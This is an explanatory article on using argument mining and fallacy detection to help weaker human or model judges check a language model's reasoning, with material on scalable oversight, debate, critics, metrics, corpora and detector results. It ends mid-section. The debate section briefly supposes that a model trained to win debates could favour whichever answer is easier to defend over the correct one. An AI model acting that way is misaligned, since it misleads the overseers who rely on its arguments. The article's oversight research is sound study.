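# Fallacy Detection and Argument Mining as Aids to Overseeing Model Reasoning

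## Arguments, fallacies and the problem of checking a model's reasoning

Argument mining automatically extracts claims, premises and the links between them from text. Fallacy detection automatically flags arguments whose support is defective in a recognised way. Fallacy researchers have worked mostly with everyday writing, such as news comments, forum threads and political debates. Both methods might also help people check large language models, which write out long stretches of reasoning before giving an answer. A tool that lays out this reasoning and marks its weak points might make it easier to decide whether to believe the answer.

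*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) allows the judge, meaning whoever decides, to be a human or a trusted model. Either one may know less than the model whose work is under review. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) names two ordinary ways this happens: the system works faster than a person can review, or it works outside the reviewer's expertise. Research on how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system is called scalable oversight.

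According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the overseer outside the laboratory is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. During training, the judge's verdict can also serve as the model's reward. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer then reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

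Rereading the answer more carefully will not always help the judge. As *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes, the judge may need to run a piece of code or look up a fact. A tool that works only on the text can show where the reasoning depends on such a fact, but it cannot supply the fact.

### Arguments and how they fail

An argument is a conclusion together with the premises that someone offers to support it. "All mammals are warm-blooded, and whales are mammals, so whales are warm-blooded" has two premises and a conclusion. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), this argument is deductively valid, because the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true. It is also sound, because it is valid and its premises are true.

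In most everyday arguments, the premises make the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. Philosophers call these arguments defeasible, because new information can overturn them. Research on fallacy detection therefore uses "valid" and "sound" more loosely, for any argument that commits no fallacy. People also leave out premises, which anyone checking the argument has to restore first. For example, most readers would take "whales are mammals, so they are warm-blooded" as complete, but it omits the premise that mammals are warm-blooded.

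The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is, though theorists dispute nearly every refinement of that idea. A formal fallacy has an invalid logical form. One example is "If the server is down, the page will not load. The server is not down. Therefore, the page will load." The conclusion doesn't follow because the page might fail to load for some other reason, and the form is invalid whatever the subject.

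An informal fallacy looks acceptable, but its premises fail to support its conclusion because of content or context. A stock example is "The end of life is death; happiness is the end of life ..." The argument looks valid because both premises use the word "end", but it means "finish" in the first and "purpose" in the second. Few familiar fallacies are strictly formal. Begging the question, in which a premise restates the conclusion, is formally valid, so a program that checked only logical form would miss it.

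An argument can also go wrong without committing any recognised fallacy. Suppose a model writes that every bounded sequence of numbers converges, that a certain sequence is bounded, and that the sequence therefore converges. The argument is valid in form and uses its terms consistently, but its first premise is false, because the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on is bounded but never settles on a value. A reader who has studied analysis will see this at once, but other readers will see no reason to doubt the premise. This is a technical error, meaning a mistake of fact, calculation, rule or inference that takes subject knowledge to recognise. A judge who knows less than the model is poorly equipped to catch such errors.

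### Schemes and critical questions

Much informal reasoning follows a fairly small number of reusable patterns, called argumentation schemes. The philosopher Douglas Walton did much of the work of cataloguing them. One of the best-known schemes is argument from expert opinion. In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) gives its premises as "the source is an expert in the subject the claim belongs to" and "the source asserts the claim", and its conclusion as "the claim is true".

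Logic textbooks traditionally filed this pattern under fallacies, as the appeal to authority. Walton's view is that many arguments of this kind are reasonable but defeasible. People have to rely on doctors and scientists, and can go badly wrong when they do. The scheme therefore covers good and bad arguments alike, and separating them is the work of critical questions, the checks that an argument of a given scheme must survive. For expert opinion Walton lists six:

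- Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert?
- Field: is the source an expert in the field to which the claim belongs?
- Opinion: what did the source actually say, and does it imply the claim?
- Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable?
- Consistency: does the claim fit with what other experts say?
- Backup evidence: does the source's statement rest on evidence?

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, illustrate the method with two arguments for the same climate claim, one citing a named climatologist and the other a talk-show host. Both follow the scheme for expert opinion and could use nearly the same words. The first argument stands because the climatologist is an expert speaking within the right field, but the second commits the fallacy of appeal to authority because the host fails the expertise question.

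Grammar doesn't distinguish the two arguments, so a reader has to know what climatologists and talk-show hosts are likely to know. Job titles make that easy, but if the arguments gave only two unfamiliar surnames, a reader or a machine would have to look them up.

The claim is the same in both versions, and exposing the host's lack of expertise does not show that it is false. The philosopher John Pollock, whose work Walton uses, distinguished a rebutter, which is a reason to think a claim false, from an undercutter, which only breaks the link between a claim and the reason given for it. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red, until one learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer evidence that it is. A fallacy flag works like an undercutter, because it gives a judge grounds to stop relying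 on one reason but leaves open whether the model's answer is right.

Walton treats critical questioning as a procedure with turns. When someone raises a critical question, the argument lapses until its proponent answers adequately, and then it stands provisionally until the next question. Because a questioner could in principle go on forever, this raises a problem of burden of proof. Walton observed that some critical questions defeat an argument merely by being asked, while others have no force until the questioner backs them with evidence. Carneades, a computer system for modelling arguments, handles this by assigning the burden separately for each question of each scheme. An automated critic would raise the same problem, because software can very easily generate doubts about any argument, and a judge who had to treat every doubt as a defeat would accept nothing.

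### Measuring a detector

A fallacy detector has two tasks: detection, which is deciding whether an argument is fallacious, and classification, which is naming the fallacy. A system that labelled the talk-show argument a slippery slope would have detected the fallacy but misclassified it.

To score a detector, researchers compare its output with human labels, known as the gold standard. Suppose that 200 arguments carry such labels, with 40 marked fallacious and 160 marked sound, and that a detector produces these counts:

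| | Labelled fallacious | Labelled sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Detector passes | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, for which *A review of model evaluation metrics for machine learning* gives the usual formula:

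F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The false-positive rate is the share of sound arguments that the detector flags, here 20 of 160, or 12.5 percent.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 170 of 200, or 85 percent. This makes the detector look better than it is, because a program that never flagged anything would reach 80 percent on the same arguments. Many studies therefore report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. In the table, F1 for the "sound" label is about 0.90, so macro-F1 is about 0.78, compared with about 0.44 for the program that never flags anything. For classification, macro-F1 averages over all the fallacy types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

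Most detectors produce a score and flag whatever passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Google advises developers to favour recall when misses do more harm than false alarms. A judge reviewing a model's reasoning might well favour recall too, but can work through only a limited number of false alarms.

A detector's precision falls sharply when flaws are rare. Suppose the detector in the table reads 2,000 arguments, of which still only 40 are fallacious. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it catches 30 of the fallacious arguments and wrongly flags 245 of the 1,960 sound ones. Only 30 of its 275 flags are now right, about 11 percent, and F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.19. A capable model may make few mistakes per page, so precision measured on a dataset in which a fifth of the arguments are fallacious is a poor guide to how the tool would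 perform on that model's work.

All of these scores take the human labels as correct. To find out how far that is reasonable, researchers have two or more people label the same arguments independently and measure their agreement. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people labelling at random would sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the formula that Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give, P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement one would expect by chance:

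κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

The counts above also give a kappa if the rows are one annotator's verdicts and the columns are another's. The two agree on 170 of 200 arguments, so P<sub>o</sub> is 0.85. One annotator calls 25 percent of the arguments fallacious and the other 20 percent. By chance they would both say "fallacious" 5 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.20) and both say "sound" 60 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.80), so P<sub>e</sub> is 0.65. Kappa is 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

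For more than two annotators, Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula and calculates observed agreement from the share of annotator pairs who agree on each item. Both versions assume that every annotator gives every item exactly one label, which suits fallacy labelling poorly because one argument can contain two fallacies.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. For example, two annotators might agree that 95 of 100 arguments are sound and 1 is fallacious, but disagree on the other 4, with each calling 2 of those fallacious. They agree 96 percent of the time, yet kappa is only about 0.31, because they would agree 94 percent of the time by chance. Singh and colleagues report a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, for this reason. A low kappa on a dataset with few fallacies may therefore reflect the mix of labels as well as real disagreement.

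### Critics, debates and step-by-step checks

Researchers in scalable oversight have their own methods for helping a judge, and any fallacy tool would have to work alongside those methods or compete with them.

A critic is a model that writes objections to an answer for a judge to read. In the set-up that Elasky and colleagues use, one model proposes a solution and argues for it, a critic reads the solution and states whether it agrees, and a weaker judge then rules the solution correct or incorrect. Critics sometimes invent problems, so the judge has to verify what the critic writes. A judge who merely reports that the critic disagreed has left the decision to the critic. A fallacy detector that explains its flags is in effect a critic limited to a fixed list of objections.

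In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who is less capable than they are. Irving and colleagues hoped in 2018 that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute, which would give the honest side an advantage. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer with no opponent. Recchia and colleagues describe one way debate could fail. A model may reach an answer through pattern recognition that it cannot put into words, and training it to win debates could then reward whichever answer is easier to defend rather than the one more likely to be right. Experiments with debate have had mixed results.

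Step-by-step checking, or process supervision, evaluates the intermediate steps a model writes on the way to an answer (its reasoning trace), while outcome supervision scores only the final answer. Typically people label individual steps as correct or incorrect, and researchers train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict those labels. One public dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to mathematics problems. The method suits work in which someone can verify each step on the spot. Open-ended tasks often lack step labels, and Recchia and colleagues consider it an open question whether a checker trained on mathematics would find errors in medicine or law. Fallacy labels and critical questions apply to prose on any subject, which is the main reason to consider them here.

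### What has to hold for the methods to help

Three things have to hold before argument mining and fallacy detection can improve a judge's decisions.

The tool has to recover an argument's structure correctly. Suppose a model writes that a patient has a fever and a raised white-cell count, so infection is likely, although the chest scan was clear. If the tool records the scan as support for the conclusion, when it is evidence against it, every later check applies to an argument the model never made. A tool that can find flaws only in arguments it has recovered correctly will find at most 60 percent of all flaws if it recovers four arguments in five and catches three-quarters of the flaws in those.

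A detector also has to distinguish flawed arguments from sound ones, even when the two look similar. If it flagged every appeal to expert opinion, it would catch the talk-show host and every other case of that fallacy, but it would also flag the climatologist. The judge would learn only that someone had cited a source, which was already clear from the text. The bounded-sequence argument is a harder case because its flaw is a false mathematical premise, and there is nothing wrong with the pattern of the argument.

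Finally, the tool's flags have to improve the judge's decisions. Even an accurate tool can fail to do this, because the judge may have already noticed the problems it flags, may dismiss a correct flag as a quibble, or may reject a good answer because of a mistaken flag. Measuring the improvement requires comparing judges with and without the tool on the same answers, and a detector's F1 score is not a substitute for that comparison.

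Even a count of correct verdicts can mislead. Recchia and colleagues observe that most oversight studies have measured whether judges reach the right verdict, and far fewer have checked whether judges who reject a flawed solution have found its actual flaw. A judge who rejects the bounded-sequence argument because it sounds overconfident gets the verdict right, but may well reject a correct proof written in the same tone.

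## How argument mining turns text into a map of claims and support

Before a tool can check an argument, it has to recover the argument's structure from prose. Argument mining does this in four steps, which *End-to-End Argument Mining through Autoregressive Argumentative Structure Prediction* (2025) treats as separate subtasks. A system finds the stretches of text that belong to an argument, labels each one a claim or a premise, decides which pairs are linked, and labels each link as support or attack. The result is a graph with statements as nodes and links as arrows. A claim here is any statement the writer argues for, even if it is also a reason for something else.

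### One paragraph, step by step

Savingy and Yun (2025), in *AMELIA*, reproduce an example from a corpus of 112 very short argumentative texts. The paragraph is about recycling in Berlin. Its annotators divided it into five units, which run roughly as follows:

1. Sorting rubbish properly all the time is a nuisance.
2. Three smelly bags stand in the kitchen, and each goes into a different bin.
3. Germany still produces far too much rubbish.
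4. Resources go to waste when recyclable material ends up in the incinerator.
5. Berliners should lead the way in sorting waste.

Every sentence in this paragraph belongs to the argument, though in most texts a system also has to skip greetings, background and asides. Deciding where one unit ends and the next begins takes more judgement. Units 3 and 4 were one sentence joined by "and", which another annotator could reasonably have kept whole.

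Unit 5 is the main claim, and the other units are reasons for or against it. Five units form 20 ordered pairs, because a link from 1 to 5 is different from a link from 5 to 1, and most of those pairs have no link at all. The annotators' finished graph contains only these:

| From | To | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 | Unit 1 | support |
| Unit 1 | Unit 5 | attack |
| Units 3 and 4 together | the link from 1 to 5 | undercut |

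Units 3 and 4 give reasons to sort even if it is a nuisance, so the annotators marked them as attacking the link between units 1 and 5, which Pollock would call an undercutter. Many annotation schemes allow links only between statements. Under such a scheme, units 3 and 4 would probably appear as support for unit 5, producing a quite different graph of the same text.

Some schemes also record how premises combine. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linked premises, which support a conclusion only together, from convergent premises, which each support it separately. This matters when checking an argument, because the whole inference fails if one linked premise is false, but convergent premises can still support the conclusion without the false one.

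### What the corpora contain

The most common test bed is a set of 402 persuasive essays that Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych annotated. Students had posted the essays to an online forum to get feedback. The corpus contains 2,257 claims and 3,832 premises, with support and attack links between them. The essays are fairly easy to analyse because they are well organised and connecting words mark the reasoning.

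AbstRCT consists of 500 medical texts, mainly abstracts of randomised controlled trials. They are much shorter than the essays but full of specialist vocabulary. The annotators used a third kind of link, partial attack, for weaker opposition.

Two other well-known corpora, UKP and args.me, test only whether a system can relate a given statement to a topic or thesis. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) describes UKP as more than 25,000 sentences from online comments on eight disputed topics, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. Crowd workers marked each sentence as an argument for, an argument against, or no argument. (Some papers also use the name UKP for the student essays, which are a different corpus.) The args.me corpus contains arguments extracted from debate websites with hand-written rules, each for or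 against a stated thesis. Because both corpora supply the statements, a high score doesn't show that a system can find an argument in running text.

Savingy and Yun gathered 19 corpora, including two fallacy corpora. Most of the texts are essays, debates, comments and encyclopedia articles, and a model's reasoning about a technical problem doesn't resemble any of these.

### How the methods developed

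The first systems relied on hand-designed features, such as a sentence's position, grammar and connecting words. A statistical classifier learned which features went with claims and which with premises. To find where each of these components began and ended, researchers often used a conditional random field, which tags every word in a sequence as beginning a component, inside one or outside any. Stab and Gurevych's version reached a macro-F1 of 0.867 at finding components in their essay corpus.

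Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa removed the need for hand-made features. These neural networks have already learned from large amounts of text to represent each word in its context, and researchers fine-tune them on labelled arguments. They still need many examples of every label. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on the student essays, with only 160 attack links in the training data. The smaller model scored an F1 of 0.07 on attacks, and the larger one scored 0.17.

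Researchers now also fine-tune models that generate text. Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, trained models to copy out a passage and insert tags around each claim and premise, which does the first two steps at once. But the models make copying errors, and even the best, Llama 3 8B, reproduced only about 92 percent of the text exactly. In the same team's earlier paper, *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection* (2026), a model changed "least restrictive environment" to "less restrictive environment" while tagging. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Small LLMs for Argument Mining in Education*, found that small models kept correcting children's spelling, so they spell-checked the essays first. An unflagged change to a number or a "not" would be much more serious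 in a tool for checking reasoning, but software can catch it by comparing the copy with the original.

Larger models can do argument mining from instructions alone. Pirozelli and colleagues split the task into a series of prompts to OpenAI models, including GPT-5. The model lists the components in response to one prompt and picks the main conclusion in response to another. The system then prompts it to identify which components support or attack that conclusion, repeats this for each of those components, and continues until it has placed every component it can. Because these prompts deal with one conclusion at a time, the model doesn't have to work out the whole graph at once.

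Baba and Chudziak used several copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. A "manager" estimates how likely each label is for a pair of statements. If it is less than 70 percent confident, two debaters argue for the two most likely labels. A judge then decides, and is instructed to penalise links that the text doesn't support.

### Scores by subtask

The scores depend heavily on whether the system has to find the spans itself.

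| Spans | Subtask | Texts | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given | Claim or premise | Several corpora, balanced labels | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (Savingy and Yun) | 90% |
| Given | Support, attack or no link | Several corpora, balanced labels | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (Savingy and Yun) | 87% |
| Given | Support, attack or no link | Student essays | Gemini 2.5 debate (Baba and Chudziak) | macro-F1 0.59 |
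| Given | For, against or no argument | UKP | GPT-5.2 (Pietroń and colleagues) | accuracy 78% |
| Given | For or against | args.me | GPT-5.2 (Pietroń and colleagues) | accuracy 92% |
| Given | Link or no link | AbstRCT | Prompted pipeline (Pirozelli and colleagues) | F1 0.52 |
| Given | Link or no link | Student essays | Prompted pipeline (Pirozelli and colleagues) | F1 0.23 |
| Not given | Find and label components | Student essays | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (Elguendouze and colleagues) | macro-F1 0.89 |
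| Not given | Find and label components | Informal web texts | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (Elguendouze and colleagues) | macro-F1 0.56 |
| Not given | Link or no link | AbstRCT | Prompted pipeline (Pirozelli and colleagues) | F1 0.21 |
| Not given | Link or no link | Student essays | Prompted pipeline (Pirozelli and colleagues) | F1 below 0.01 |

Part of the gap between 87 percent and 0.59 on the same three labels comes from differences between the test sets. Savingy and Yun used equal numbers of each label, whereas about two-thirds of Baba and Chudziak's pairs had no link and only 42 of 2,407 were attacks. Real documents are much more like the second set. The systems also differ, since Savingy and Yun trained theirs on the task and Baba and Chudziak did not.

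Debate added little. With the 70 percent threshold, the system debated 332 pairs, corrected 84 wrong labels and changed 48 correct labels to wrong ones. When it debated every pair, it corrected 249 labels and made 236 wrong, and macro-F1 fell to 0.561. A single prompt to the stronger Gemini model scored 0.578, so debate's best score of 0.585 was a very small gain, and Baba and Chudziak did not test whether it was statistically significant. In many of the cases where debate introduced an error, the manager's label had been correct and a debater's argument led the judge to reject it.

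When Pietroń and colleagues tested models on UKP, the models most often erred by treating a neutral sentence as an argument, as did GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. On the death penalty, 43 percent of the three best models' errors were neutral sentences classified as opposition, which suggests that the models relied on the usual positions in a familiar debate. They also made errors on sentences with "but" or "although", sometimes mistaking a point the writer conceded for the one the writer was making.

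### Finding the spans

Fine-tuned models do well on student essays even from raw text. Llama 3 8B scored 0.893, slightly above the 0.886 that Stab and Gurevych measured for human annotators. Elguendouze and colleagues warn against concluding that the model beats people, because it learned to imitate one fixed set of labels. The main scoring method also helped the model by leaving out words that no longer lined up after it miscopied something. When the team realigned the texts, the score fell to 0.845. Favero and colleagues report a similar F1 of 0.875 for dividing school essays into segments, but in their task every word belongs to a segment, so the model only has to place the boundaries.

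Performance drops as the writing becomes looser. Elguendouze and colleagues' best score was 0.76 on US presidential debates and 0.56 on informal web texts. Without fine-tuning, their small models mostly scored below 0.23 on all three kinds of text they tested.

Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that finding spans is the main bottleneck for their prompted pipeline. On AbstRCT, its F1 for links rose from 0.21 to 0.52 when they supplied the correct spans. They present 0.52 as an improvement on the 0.40 that fine-tuned systems had reached by 2022, but the comparison is unfair because the older system had to find its own spans.

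The size of the bottleneck also depends on how spans are scored. A span counted as correct only if it matched the human one exactly, so one extra word made it a miss and removed every link attached to it. The pipeline's F1 for spans on the essays was 0.33 under this rule, but about 0.82 when Pirozelli and colleagues accepted spans with a similarity of at least 0.6. The pipeline usually found the right passage but started or ended it in a slightly different place, which would rarely bother a human reader. Links are a separate problem in the longer texts. Even with perfect spans, the pipeline scored only 0.23 for links on the essays, well below the 0.56 that the 2022 system scored with spans it had found itself.

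Real span errors do compound. Suppose that a system finds each span with probability 0.8 and, once it has both ends of a link, labels the link correctly with probability 0.8. If the errors are independent, a link survives with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

so only about half the links in the text reach the graph correctly. A chain of four statements joined by three links survives whole with probability 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.21. Errors probably cluster in difficult passages, which would make these figures somewhat too pessimistic. If a system always found or missed both ends of a link together, 0.64 of the links would survive.

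Pirozelli and colleagues also ran their pipeline on 42 textbook arguments, averaging about 330 characters each, and ignored small differences in wording. It found 73 percent of the components and got 81 percent of the links between matched components right. The same calculation suggests that it recovered about 43 percent of all links (0.73 × 0.73 × 0.81). Some of the misses were harmless, because the system merged two sentences that the textbook kept apart.

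### When the annotators are wrong

Some apparent model errors are mistakes in the human labels. In an earlier version of *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025) tested models on 200 UKP sentences about the minimum wage. GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators on 31 sentences and o3-mini on 35. The researchers reread the 46 distinct sentences in dispute and judged that the annotators were wrong in 13 of GPT-4o's cases and 10 of o3-mini's. GPT-4o had often answered "no argument", and the researchers found that many of those sentences, read alone, didn't clearly show which side they supported.

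Counting these cases as correct raises GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.5 to 91 percent and o3-mini's from 82.5 to 87.5 percent. The revised figures are probably upper estimates, because the researchers reread only the disagreements, so a model's answer still counted as correct when the annotator had made the same mistake.

The 2026 edition repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 and the annotators disagreed. A new annotator agreed with GPT-5.2 on 87 of them, about a fifth, nearly all borderline. The other 355 still counted as model errors. Label errors are therefore common enough to make small differences between systems meaningless, but they don't explain most of the models' errors.

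Annotators also overlook arguments. Elguendouze and colleagues found that their model had tagged a former teacher's statement, in a web text, that every child deserves equal access to education. The human annotators had not marked the statement, so the model lost points for a reasonable answer.

### Premises that nobody wrote down

The hardest part of an argument to extract is the part that isn't in the text. Philosophers call an argument with a missing premise or conclusion an enthymeme. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) defines the task formally. Given the stated premises P and the conclusion c, the annotator looks for a set of unstated elements Δ that closes the gap:

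P ∪ Δ ⊢ c

The stated and unstated premises together must logically entail the conclusion. The unstated premises, Δ, can include both facts and rules of inference. The annotator takes the rules from argumentation schemes. For an argument from expert opinion, the missing rule would be that whatever an expert asserts about their field is true.

Entailment alone is a very weak test, because an annotator can make any argument valid by adding "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion." The definition therefore uses schemes to limit what an annotator may add. But it also turns each scheme into a strict rule, which makes an argument from expert opinion valid even though experts are sometimes wrong. A strict rule leaves no room for the critical questions that decide whether a particular expert should be believed.

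Language models readily supply missing premises. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), DeepSeek v3.2 receives a premise and a claim and writes one, two or three intermediate steps. The researchers used the same method to produce unhelpful premises, which leave the claim unsupported or contradict it. Plausible steps supplied by a model are therefore poor evidence that the writer had those steps in mind.

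Suppose a model writes only "The sequence is bounded, so it converges." A tool could add the false premise that every bounded sequence converges, in which case the argument contains a serious mistake. It could instead add that this sequence never decreases, along with the theorem that every bounded sequence of that kind converges, and the argument may then be sound. The sentence doesn't show which premises the model meant, so a tool that always chose the more charitable reading would hide the error if the model had relied on the false one.

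Two human raters gave the unstated premises in Pirozelli and colleagues' textbook graphs an average of 2.86 out of 3 for adequacy, which is an easier standard to meet than matching a fixed answer. One graph contained the same added premise twice. Another mapped an argument that God must guide beavers, because they build excellent dams without any culture to learn from. The system added the premise that if natural or cultural causes can't explain an animal's complex behaviour, divine inspiration is the correct explanation. This helps a critic because it makes the argument's weakest step explicit, but the graph shows the premise as an ordinary supporting node and doesn't mark it as doubtful.

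A support arrow records that the writer offered one statement as a reason for another, not that the reason is good. Some graphs also remove evidence of a flaw. Pirozelli and colleagues' system doesn't allow loops, and it can merge statements that paraphrase each other or form a circle. An argument that begs the question could therefore lose the repetition that makes it fallacious.

A graph also does not show whether any premise is true. If a correct theorem replaced the false premise about bounded sequences, the graph would have the same nodes and arrows.

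## How fallacy detectors are built and what they are trained on

A fallacy detector should judge whether the support in an argument is good, which an argument graph does not show. Most detectors work directly from the text, without building a graph. They rely on labelled examples or written definitions of each fallacy, so what they can find depends heavily on where those examples or definitions came from.

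### What goes in and what comes out

The coarsest detectors label a whole text, such as a comment of four or five sentences under a news story. The label is either a yes or no for whether the text contains a fallacy, or the name of one fallacy, such as slippery slope. It doesn't show where in the text the fallacy occurs.

Other detectors classify one sentence at a time. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on US presidential debates. Systems received each sentence as text, audio or both, and could also use everything said earlier in the debate. Annotators had labelled "Governor Carter apparently doesn't know the facts" as ad hominem, an attack on the person, and "We have to practice what we preach" as a slogan. Neither sentence contains both a premise and a conclusion,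 so some of these labels describe rhetoric more than reasoning.

Span-level detectors mark the exact words that contain a fallacy. *DISPUTool 3.0* (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues, 2025) presents a web tool that does this for political debates. In the paper's example, a candidate explains that many Muslim Americans ask the same question because "there's been a lot of very divisive, dark things said about Muslims". The tool marks this clause as an appeal to emotion, and a language model then rewrites it to say that numerous statements about Muslims have caused division and concern. The rewrite makes the tone calmer but doesn't change the candidate's reasoning.

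Spans are the most useful output for a judge because they show where to look. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) argued for marking them in propaganda detection because a system that identifies individual techniques can explain why it flagged an article. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a competition on propaganda in the news, split the task into finding the fragments and naming the technique in each. *ProBel* (2026) stores a yes-or-no label, the techniques, their spans and a written explanation for every text. The explanations were produced last, from the finished labels, so they justify the annotators' verdicts rather than test them.

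### Where the examples come from

One way to get labelled fallacies is to ask people to write them. *Argotario* (Habernal, Hannemann and colleagues, 2017) is an online game about everyday fallacies that collected arguments from its players. For *CoCoLoFa*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) paid 143 crowd workers to comment on news articles. Each worker read an article, answered questions about it, and usually received the definition of a fallacy to commit. Some workers were instead told to write comments without a fallacy, which gave the dataset its sound examples. After the worker wrote a draft, GPT-4 suggested a revision and gave an example. The interface blocked pasting, so workers had to type their comments, and most paraphrased the suggestion or added details. Two experts read 237 of the comments and found 12 that resembled a fallacy but were valid.

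Other researchers collected examples that someone had already labelled. *Breaking Down the Invisible Wall of Informal Fallacies in Online Discussions* (Sahai, Balalau and Horincar, 2021) used Reddit comments that mention a fallacy by name as rough labels, then cleaned the data. *Logical Fallacy Detection* (Jin, Lalwani and colleagues, 2022) introduced LOGIC, a dataset taken mostly from quiz websites for students. Its items are short and meant to be recognisable, such as the complaint that it rains every time the speaker washes the car.

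Annotating existing texts is slower but gives more realistic material. Jin and colleagues also had annotators mark fallacies in climate journalism, where the mix of types was very different. Circular claims make up 7 percent of the quiz examples but only 0.5 percent of the climate ones.

| Dataset | Material | Size | Types | Items without a fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario (2017) | Short dialogues from a game | 1,338 texts | 5 | 429 |
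| Propaganda corpus (2019) | News articles | 451 articles | 18 techniques | Unmarked sentences |
| Reddit (2021) | Online comments | 3,358 comments | 8 | 1,650 |
| LOGIC (2022) | Student quizzes | 2,449 texts | 13 | None |
| LogicClimate (2022) | Climate news | 1,079 texts | 13 | None |
| CoCoLoFa (2024) | Comments written to order | 7,706 comments | 8 | 3,130 |
| MISSCI (2024) | Health claims that misuse a study | 184 arguments | 9 | None |
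| ElecDeb60to20 | 44 US presidential debates | 2,744 fallacies | 6 | Unmarked text |
| MM-ArgFallacy2025 | US presidential debates | 18,925 sentences for detection, 3,388 for classification | 6 | Most sentences |

The propaganda corpus covers 18 techniques, including loaded language and repetition, and Yeh and colleagues count 12 of them as logical fallacies. *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* (2021) split the corpus into about 20,000 labelled sentences, which made it easier to use but discarded the exact spans.

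### Fine-tuned classifiers

Many detectors are encoders such as BERT, fine-tuned on one of these datasets. A common variant starts from a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The system pairs the text with a statement for each fallacy type, such as "The text has the logical fallacy of slippery slope", and picks the statement that the model scores as most likely to follow from the text.

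On CoCoLoFa's own test set in 2024, Yeh and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.86 for detecting fallacies with BERT and 0.87 for classifying them with a variant of BERT. Prompted GPT-4o scored at most 0.79 and 0.85. Detection was much worse on 500 real comments from the *New York Times*, where the fine-tuned BERT scored 0.28 and GPT-4o scored 0.34. About four in five of GPT-4o's flags were wrong. Part of the problem was that CoCoLoFa covers only eight types of fallacy, and the expert who labelled the comments found many others, such as ad hominem. Counting these raises BERT's score to 0.53 and GPT-4o's to 0.61, but nearly half of GPT-4o's flags were still wrong.

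Newer results on political debates are no better. In the MM-ArgFallacy2025 test set, drawn from two debates in 2024, 229 of the 2,175 sentences are fallacious. The organisers' RoBERTa baseline was the best text-only detector, with an F1 of 0.277, and adding audio raised the best score only to 0.285. A program that flagged every sentence would score 0.19. When sentences were already known to be fallacious and the task was to identify the type of fallacy, the best classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.486.

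Mancini and colleagues give 0.34 as the best text-only detection score in their abstract, but no test result in their paper is that high. The figure matches the validation score of one team, Cantín Larumbe and Chust Vendrell (2025, *Argumentative Fallacy Detection in Political Debates*), which scored 0.22 on the test. That team's validation accuracy was 90.3 percent, slightly below the 90.8 percent a program would get by never flagging anything.

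Some evidence suggests that argument mining helps detect fallacies. The detector in DISPUTool 3.0 processes claims, premises, links and parts of speech alongside the words of a debate. Goffredo and colleagues report that it scored a macro-F1 of 0.739 on the older debates, compared with 0.709 for BERT alone.

### Hiding the content

Some fallacies have a recognisable form, and Jin and colleagues tried to make a classifier focus on it. One example is the argument that if Joe eats greasy food he will feel sick, and Joe feels sick, so he must have eaten greasy food. Their system links "he" to Joe, finds phrases that repeat or paraphrase each other, and replaces each group of matching phrases with a placeholder. The result is roughly "If Joe does X, Joe will Y; Joe did Y, so Joe did X." The system also replaces the name of each fallacy with its general form, so that the model compares one pattern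 with another.

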